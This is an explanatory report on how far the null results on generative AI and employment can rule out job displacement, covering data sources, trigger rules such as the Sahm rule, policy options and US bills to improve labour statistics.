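*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives the lab's 95% interval for the average exposed occupation in early 2026 as about 0.008 percentage points of national employment either way. That is about 13,000 jobs per occupation, or more than 4% of the jobs in an occupation with 300,000 workers.

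Even with a perfect sample, some losses would not appear in the occupational mix. A company may hire an experienced analyst instead of a trainee, or an analyst may lose a salaried post and start consulting alone. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, reports that solo self-employment rose 20% in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–23 and 2025, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. She cautions that household surveys cannot show whether people became self-employed because they saw an opportunity or because employers were hiring less.

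At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% whose occupations score zero. They found that the gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The smallest change they could detect was roughly 1 percentage point, so they would expect to see unemployment in the exposed group double from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled in the Great Recession. The paper was current to 8 March 2026, when, according to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected a chart with reversed labels, so it leaves out most of 2026.

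Meng and Chen repeated this comparison with data to January 2026. Unemployment in the exposed group had risen by 0.21 points relative to the other group, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.58. The same comparison showed a larger rise of 0.31 points over a similar period from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, so the recent increase is not a sign of an AI effect.

AI could remove many jobs without causing a relative rise of 1 point in unemployment, because unemployment is usually temporary. Suppose AI removes 100,000 jobs a month from the exposed group of about 43 million workers. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of the people affected become unemployed, and that 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. The extra unemployment would level off at about 56,000 people (25,000 / 0.45), or 0.13 points, even though AI would have removed 3.6 million jobs after three years.

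Even if everyone affected became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.5 percentage points. The rise would be larger if displaced workers took longer than others to find jobs, as Ahn and Carollo's results suggest they might. Still, a flat unemployment rate is weak evidence against a slow, steady loss of jobs.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, July 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reaches a similar conclusion to the other null results using a less formal method. It tracks public data on AI's capabilities and costs, business investment and adoption, productivity, and jobs. Its labour indicators include unemployment and participation by age, and layoffs and job openings in the information sector. It concludes that the economy is in a "buildout phase" rather than at the start of broad displacement, with effects on jobs still concentrated in certain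 groups.

This is a reasonable description of the trends, but the note does not estimate AI's effect on employment or give a margin of error, so readers cannot use it to work out the largest job loss consistent with the data. Soto and his co-authors also point to surveys suggesting that many businesses use AI only lightly, so large effects on jobs would be surprising at this stage.

Fairlie and Wu use some of the most recent data, focusing on June to August 2026 because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. This timing helps their test detect graduates who cannot find a first job, but three months of data on a narrow group leave plenty of room for error.

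### How large a loss the data allow

In their main calculation, Meng and Chen estimate the largest employment response to AI that the null results don't rule out. They start with a national survey in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 report how much they use generative AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, these workers used it for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Over the dates that match the Budget Lab comparison, each hour of work with AI saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.

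Meng and Chen use a benchmark they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the saved time into lower employment. An occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would then have about 3.5% fewer workers than it otherwise would.

They use CPS records to re-estimate the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations between early 2022 and early 2026. Employment grew about 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations, with a 95% interval from roughly 5.0% less growth to 7.6% more.

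The last step is to work out what response to AI would produce the 5.0% loss at the bottom of that interval. Exposure scores measure which tasks AI covers, not how many hours people use it, so Meng and Chen assume that AI hours rise in proportion to the score. Their figures then imply that workers in the exposed occupations do about 12.8 percentage points more of their work with AI than those in the comparison group. In simplified form:

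relative job loss ≈ response × extra share of work done with AI

| | Response per unit of AI time | Relative job loss in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0% |
| Full conversion | 0.36 | 4.6% |
| Largest response the data allow | 0.39 | 5.0% |

The largest response compatible with the data is 0.39, which is above the benchmark of 0.36. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that every hour saved with AI became an hour of lost employment.

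The margin is small. Adjusting for pre-pandemic employment trends gives limits between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on the year in which the trend starts. One of these versions excluded full conversion in an earlier run with 499 random resamples of the data, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen used nearly two million. A second comparison, adapted from an earlier study by Chandar, has a wider margin, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

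None of this is evidence that such losses occurred. The best estimate is a small relative gain in exposed occupations, and the interval includes larger gains as well as losses. Meng and Chen also got a limit of 0.39 when they ran the same test on 2015 to 2019, before generative AI could have caused any loss, so the limit mostly reflects how imprecise the survey is.

### Assumptions and scale

The limit of 0.39 also depends on several assumptions:

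- Employment responds to AI time equally strongly in every occupation.
- AI hours rise in proportion to exposure scores.
- The people in the AI-use survey are comparable with those in the CPS.
- No other cause, such as remote work, made employment in exposed and less exposed occupations diverge.
- AI does not affect employment in the comparison group.

If displaced workers move into less exposed jobs, the last assumption fails and the comparison exaggerates the loss, as it can in the ADP data. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose the occupations and their weights after seeing the relevant results.

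In October 2026, 163.6 million people were employed in the United States. Saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their work would be equivalent to about 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs. This is a benchmark, not an estimate of jobs lost, because employers can also use saved time to produce more or improve quality, and workers may have an easier day.

Total employment could still grow despite a shortfall of that size, but more slowly than it would have without AI.

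More precise records can narrow the range. Meng and Chen use Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of Danish workplaces to calculate that lost jobs among young workers could amount to at most about two-fifths of the time that chatbots saved. They assume, among other things, that older workers' employment did not change. Their result is not on the same scale as the 0.39.

### What would sharpen the test

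Meng and Chen also used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey of occupations, comparing 686 of them between May 2022 and May 2025. If the estimate stayed the same, its standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% before the survey could rule out full conversion, which would take roughly four to eight times as much independent data.

Researchers also need to know how many hours people in each occupation work with AI. If AI hours rose just over 10% more steeply with exposure than Meng and Chen assume, the Budget Lab comparison would exclude full conversion. Across 22 broad occupational groups, however, hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as assumed. If that also held for individual occupations, the exposed and less exposed groups would differ much less in AI use, and the data would be consistent with a far larger response. Meng and Chen caution that averages for broad groups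 cannot show how steeply hours rise across individual occupations.

A bill before Congress, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions on AI use to the CPS. Palagashvili told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the questions should cover which tasks AI affects and whether it has changed people's hours. She also recommended adding better occupational information to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which have far more records than any household survey. Her other recommendation was to link businesses' answers about AI to their hiring and pay records.

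The wording of such questions would have to stay the same over time. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function, and the share reporting AI use jumped from 10% to 17%. In a study comparing the months before and after, the change in wording would have looked like a surge in adoption.

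## Deciding when to act on incomplete evidence

Governments may have to decide whether to help displaced workers before anyone can say how many there are. The table compares the main American sources they could use. The delays listed for wage and tax records come from Beech.

| Source | Who it covers | Occupation detail | Delay | Hidden groups it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | Dismissed employees who apply | Not in the weekly national count, but California publishes it | Five days nationally, under three weeks in California | Laid-off people who have taken gig work or stopped looking |
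| CPS | A sample of households | Yes, but samples for single occupations are tiny | Under a month | People on short hours, and people who want a job but are not searching |
| Job postings | Jobs that employers advertise online | Yes | Days | Jobs no longer on offer, but not the people who miss out |
| Payroll records | Employees of one payroll firm's clients | Yes | One to two months | Missing junior staff at established companies |
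| QWI | Nearly all employees | No, only industry | Four to six months, sometimes longer | Missing young recruits, including at small and new employers |
| Tax records | Employees and contractors who appear on tax forms | No, only industry | One to two years | Freelancers and platform workers |
| Displaced-worker survey | People who lost a job in the previous three years | Broad groups | Every two years | Laid-off people who took worse jobs or left the labour force |

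A graduate who starts a master's degree because nobody is hiring is hard to find in any of them.

### When the sources disagree

Sources often disagree because they count different people. Benefit claims from occupations exposed to AI have not surged in California, while payroll records show a fall in young people's employment. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who never gets a job cannot claim benefits. If claims had surged as well, layoffs would be a more likely explanation for the fall.

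Other combinations suggest other explanations. If postings fall but the QWI show steady hiring, employers may be filling jobs through referrals or posting fewer "ghost jobs". If employment shrinks at established companies but holds steady in the QWI, workers have probably moved to smaller or newer employers. If the CPS is the only source that shows no change, the loss may be too small to detect with its sample.

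Employers' survey answers seem to conflict with the payroll evidence. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, by Goldschlag, reports that over 95% of firms in a Census Bureau survey said AI had not affected their employment. The rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. But these are shares of firms, not of jobs, and only 10% to 15% of firms respond. Goldschlag also expects such answers to become less reliable, because the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is for managers to separate AI's effects from those of other changes.

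Agreement between sources can mislead. The ADP study and Ahn and Carollo's CPS study both use GPT-4's exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, so an error in those scores would affect both. A result is more convincing when it holds in sources that cover different people and use different scores.

### Acting too soon or too late

A government that responds to a false alarm spends money on job losses that never happen, but if it waits too long, displaced workers run down their savings and graduates miss the years in which they would have learned a profession.

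A simple formula shows how the balance depends on the policy. Let p be the probability that serious displacement is under way. C is the money a programme would waste if it is not, and L is the net harm that a year's delay would cause if it is. On average, acting now is better than waiting if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Suppose extra job-search help would waste $100 million if AI is not displacing workers and prevent $2 billion of harm if it is. The help is worth starting if the probability of displacement is above about 5%. Suppose also that a large wage insurance scheme, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse jobs, would waste $10 billion if AI is not displacing workers and prevent $12 billion of harm if it is. The scheme is worth starting if the probability is above about 45%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts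 it at 60% should both support the job-search help and disagree only about the wage insurance.

Cheap steps are also easier to reverse. A government can drop a survey question or close a job-search course within months, but large transfers are harder to withdraw because people plan around them.

The formula leaves out the value of learning more before deciding. That value is greatest for expensive programmes, but only if better evidence is coming. Meng and Chen estimated that the government's employer survey of occupations would need several times as much data to rule out large losses, so a government that insists on conclusive evidence could wait for years.

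### The cases for preparing and for waiting

Supporters of early action stress how quickly the effects could arrive. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that some economists expect modest near-term effects, while others, and several AI developers, warn that large ones could come within one to five years. On 2 December 2026, a task force organised by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, made 19 recommendations to be acted on ideally within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

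Some proposals go well beyond cheap preparation. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, supports the bill because he saw internet policy arrive years after the internet's consequences.

Brookings, by contrast, concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, and the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT's release as it did after commercial computers and the internet arrived. Researchers may also favour questions that the available data can answer, and may lean towards alarm because AI threatens their own kind of work. Many office jobs exposed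 to AI are spread across the country, so displaced workers may find other work nearby, unlike people in a town that loses its only factory.

These are good reasons to hesitate before spending billions of dollars on AI displacement, but much weaker reasons to put off collecting data or helping young people find work. If AI is changing so fast that today's findings are a poor guide to the future, that is true of reassuring findings too. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes Rachel Lipson's proposals for policies that would help people early in their careers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited.

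A middle course is to design programmes now and start them only if they are needed. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, led by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican speaker of the House, is preparing plans for several possible futures. A law could go further and start the help automatically when a published figure reaches a set level.

### The Sahm rule

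The best-known trigger is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm created in 2019 to start emergency government spending early in a recession. It uses the average unemployment rate over the latest three months:

Sahm indicator = latest three-month average − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the rule signaled by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It also gave signals before two of them, in December 1959 and October 1969, and a false signal in November 1976.

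The real-time Sahm rule indicator rose from 0.30 in March 2024 to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July, according to FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. The July figure is the difference between a three-month average unemployment rate of 4.13% and an earlier low of 3.60%. But by April 2026 the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*.

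Sahm doubted the signal when it appeared. She told Fortune (2024) that people leaving the labour force during the earlier labour shortages, and immigrants arriving later, could have distorted the unemployment rate. The Congressional Research Service attributed about a third of the past year's rise in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the labour force, and layoffs remained low.

The rule works poorly when displaced workers do not report being unemployed. Starting from the October 2026 figures, about 850,000 lost jobs would raise the unemployment rate by half a point if everyone affected searched for work. It would take about 4.5 million if they instead divided between new jobs, unemployment and leaving the labour force in the same proportions as in the January 2026 displaced-worker survey. The true number would probably be somewhere in between, because more people are unemployed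 in the first months after a layoff than later.

Slow displacement might never trigger the rule, because the rule compares current unemployment only with levels from the past year. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 percentage points a year, it would go from 4% to 6% in five years while the indicator stayed at about 0.4. The advocacy group Employ America argues that recession rules in general are useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one, because their designers try to avoid false alarms.

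### Comparing two triggers since 2022

A trigger based on young people's hiring could start help earlier. The table compares when each relevant signal appeared in the data with when people could have seen it.

| Signal | First appeared | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell in exposed industries (QWI) | Around the first quarter of 2023 | Raw figures by about the end of 2023, Tucker's analysis in 2026 |
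| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs fell below its level a year earlier (ADP) | October 2023 | First Stanford study in August 2025, monthly dashboard in June 2026 |
| Sahm indicator passed 0.5 | July 2024 | 2 August 2024 |

The end-of-2023 date is an estimate that allows for the usual delay and the extra quarter needed to see which recruits stayed. The October 2023 date comes from the 34 consecutive monthly declines that ADP reported up to July 2026.

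A trigger using the raw QWI figures could have started help about seven months earlier than the Sahm rule would have. In practice, the signal from young people's employment came a year later than the Sahm signal, because nobody was publishing the figures. Routine publication would have saved far more time than faster data collection.

The headline trigger would have started recession spending in August 2024, but no recession followed. It also would not have detected young people who were missing out on jobs. By November 2026, with unemployment at 4.0%, the indicator was far below 0.5, although the gap in young people's employment had kept growing.

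The hiring trigger would have correctly signaled that young people were in difficulty, but it could not have shown whether the cause was AI, high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. If the trigger had used the hiring rate, it would probably have switched off by early 2025, when the rate had largely recovered because there were fewer young workers. A trigger based on the number of hires or on employment would avoid this problem.

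A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but cause delay. In Meng and Chen's comparison with earlier recessions, a threshold of −10% for young people's relative employment would have separated the three serious slumps from nearly all the normal periods. However, two of those slumps were unrelated to generative AI. In Tucker's data, the recent loss took ten quarters to reach 12%. If it built up evenly, it passed 10% in early 2025, and the figures would have appeared that autumn.

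A trigger also needs stable definitions. One of the ADP estimates shrank by more than half between versions of the study, which would be awkward if the original figure had already triggered funding. Lawmakers would need to set the list of AI-exposed occupations in advance and decide how to handle revisions.

### Matching the help to the harm

Unemployment insurance helps the copywriter if her agency dismisses her and she looks for another job, but it does little for a graduate the agency never hired. More generous benefits could therefore cost a lot without reaching the people slower hiring has hurt most.

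Graduates and other young people need a way into work, such as subsidised first jobs or apprenticeships. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios that the United States had 530,000 active registered apprentices in August 2026, about half the administration's goal (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). Governments can offer this kind of help without proving that AI caused the shortage of entry-level jobs. It could still fail if employers use subsidies to hire people they would have hired anyway.

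Wage insurance helps people who have moved to lower-paid work. If a copywriter earned $70,000 and now earns $35,000 in a shop, a scheme that replaced half the difference would pay her $17,500 a year. It would pay nothing to someone still searching for work or to a graduate with no previous wage. Support for freelancers who lose clients would need to be based on tax records, with a rule for telling a lasting loss of work from a bad month.

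Retraining is also risky if nobody knows which jobs will last. Before paying for long courses, governments could check whether people who finish them find work in the new occupation, and compare them with similar people who did not enrol.

### Interest rates when slack is hidden

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for maximum employment and stable prices. It usually cuts interest rates when there is slack, meaning that more people could work if customers spent more. If the unemployment rate understates slack, the Fed could keep rates too high.

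Suppose unemployment is 4.0% and officials think inflation will rise if unemployment falls below 4.2%. The economy looks slightly overheated, which is an argument against cutting interest rates. But if an unusually large number of people have given up looking for work, and counting them would add 0.6 points, the comparable unemployment rate is 4.6% and officials have room to cut interest rates.

That reasoning fails if AI has permanently replaced those people's work. Lower interest rates would encourage spending, but employers might meet the extra demand by using more AI or competing for workers with scarcer skills. The unemployment rate compatible with stable inflation might then have risen to 4.6% too, in which case a rate cut would mostly raise prices.

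In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) said in February that higher unemployment during a productivity boom "may not indicate increased slack". She said that lower interest rates might not be able to relieve it without adding to inflation, and that education and workforce policies might be better suited to the problem. She also suggested that heavy investment in data centres and chips may have raised the neutral interest rate, which neither speeds up inflation nor holds back employment. If so, a given interest rate restrains the economy less than it used to. She added that this could reverse once AI's productivity gains arrive.

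Cook's argument applies better to programmers than to the whole labour market. Hiring has fallen most in leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work, so weak demand may be part of the problem and lower interest rates could help. There is also little sign that hidden slack is misleading the Federal Reserve nationally, since U-6 has risen only in proportion to the headline unemployment rate. The risk would grow if the ratio of U-6 to the headline rate started to climb.

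### Efforts to improve American data

Several bills in Congress would improve the evidence. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, introduced in December 2025, has the most detailed plan. It would create a research hub in the Labor Department and let the department hire up to 20 technical experts at a time. It would also start a pilot series on how workers move between at least 15 occupations, which could show whether former programmers are becoming sales assistants.

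The bill would also require employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses, according to PolicyRisk. Such a rule might produce little if employers can decide what counts, as New York's checkbox shows. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on 29 July 2026, according to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), but the bill was still in committee that month.

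In March 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley led a letter from nine senators asking the statistical agencies to add AI questions to existing surveys. According to Senator Warner (2026), one request was to ask employers in JOLTS, the turnover survey, for the occupations and wages of the people they hire and those who leave. The letter builds on the two senators' earlier AI Jobs Clarity Act. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing the letter. Warner and Senator Ted Budd followed in April with a separate bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, which would set up a federal framework for sharing data on AI.

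The Labor Department is building a research hub without waiting for the PREPARE Act. In April 2026 an official said it would open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The department's *AI workforce hub* page lists 41 partners that have promised to share data and insights, but in July the page still described the hub as a future project. In August Sonderling told Axios that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data, and that the department would publish the findings.

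Company data could arrive much faster than government surveys. But some of these companies sell AI, and all of them can choose what to share, so outside researchers would need to be able to check the records. Public trust in official figures is also fragile. President Trump fired the head of the BLS in 2025 after accusing her, without evidence, of rigging the data, and Sonderling acknowledged that many people no longer trust the agency. A statistic that automatically released billions of dollars would need strong protection from political interference.

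Federal statistical agencies are adding questions about AI to their surveys. In March 2026, a Census Bureau household survey found that about 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work (U.S. Census Bureau, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). The BLS plans to ask about AI in its time-use survey for two years from January 2027 (FedScoop, 2026). Neither survey will show what happened to hiring after 2022, because nobody asked the same questions then.

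The CPS may change more slowly. Its sample of 60,000 households is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) describes plans to phase in changes to the survey in 2027 and 2028. Adding questions about AI would link AI use to employment for the same people, but it would not enlarge the sample of young programmers.

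Including occupations in wage records would help more with that problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) argues for adding occupations and hours to the wage reports that nearly all employers already send to their states. It recommends this over Warner and Hawley's proposal to add questions to JOLTS, because only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month and a longer survey could discourage some of them from responding.

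With job titles, researchers could count newly hired junior copywriters at almost every employer, instead of giving everyone in an industry the same exposure score. But employers would have to match their job titles to standard occupations, and that step changed some of the ADP results.

Most states do not yet require employers to report occupations, though Beech notes that a growing number have added details such as job titles, hours or work location. A House draft spending bill for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for these records, but the federal government has limited direct authority over what states collect.
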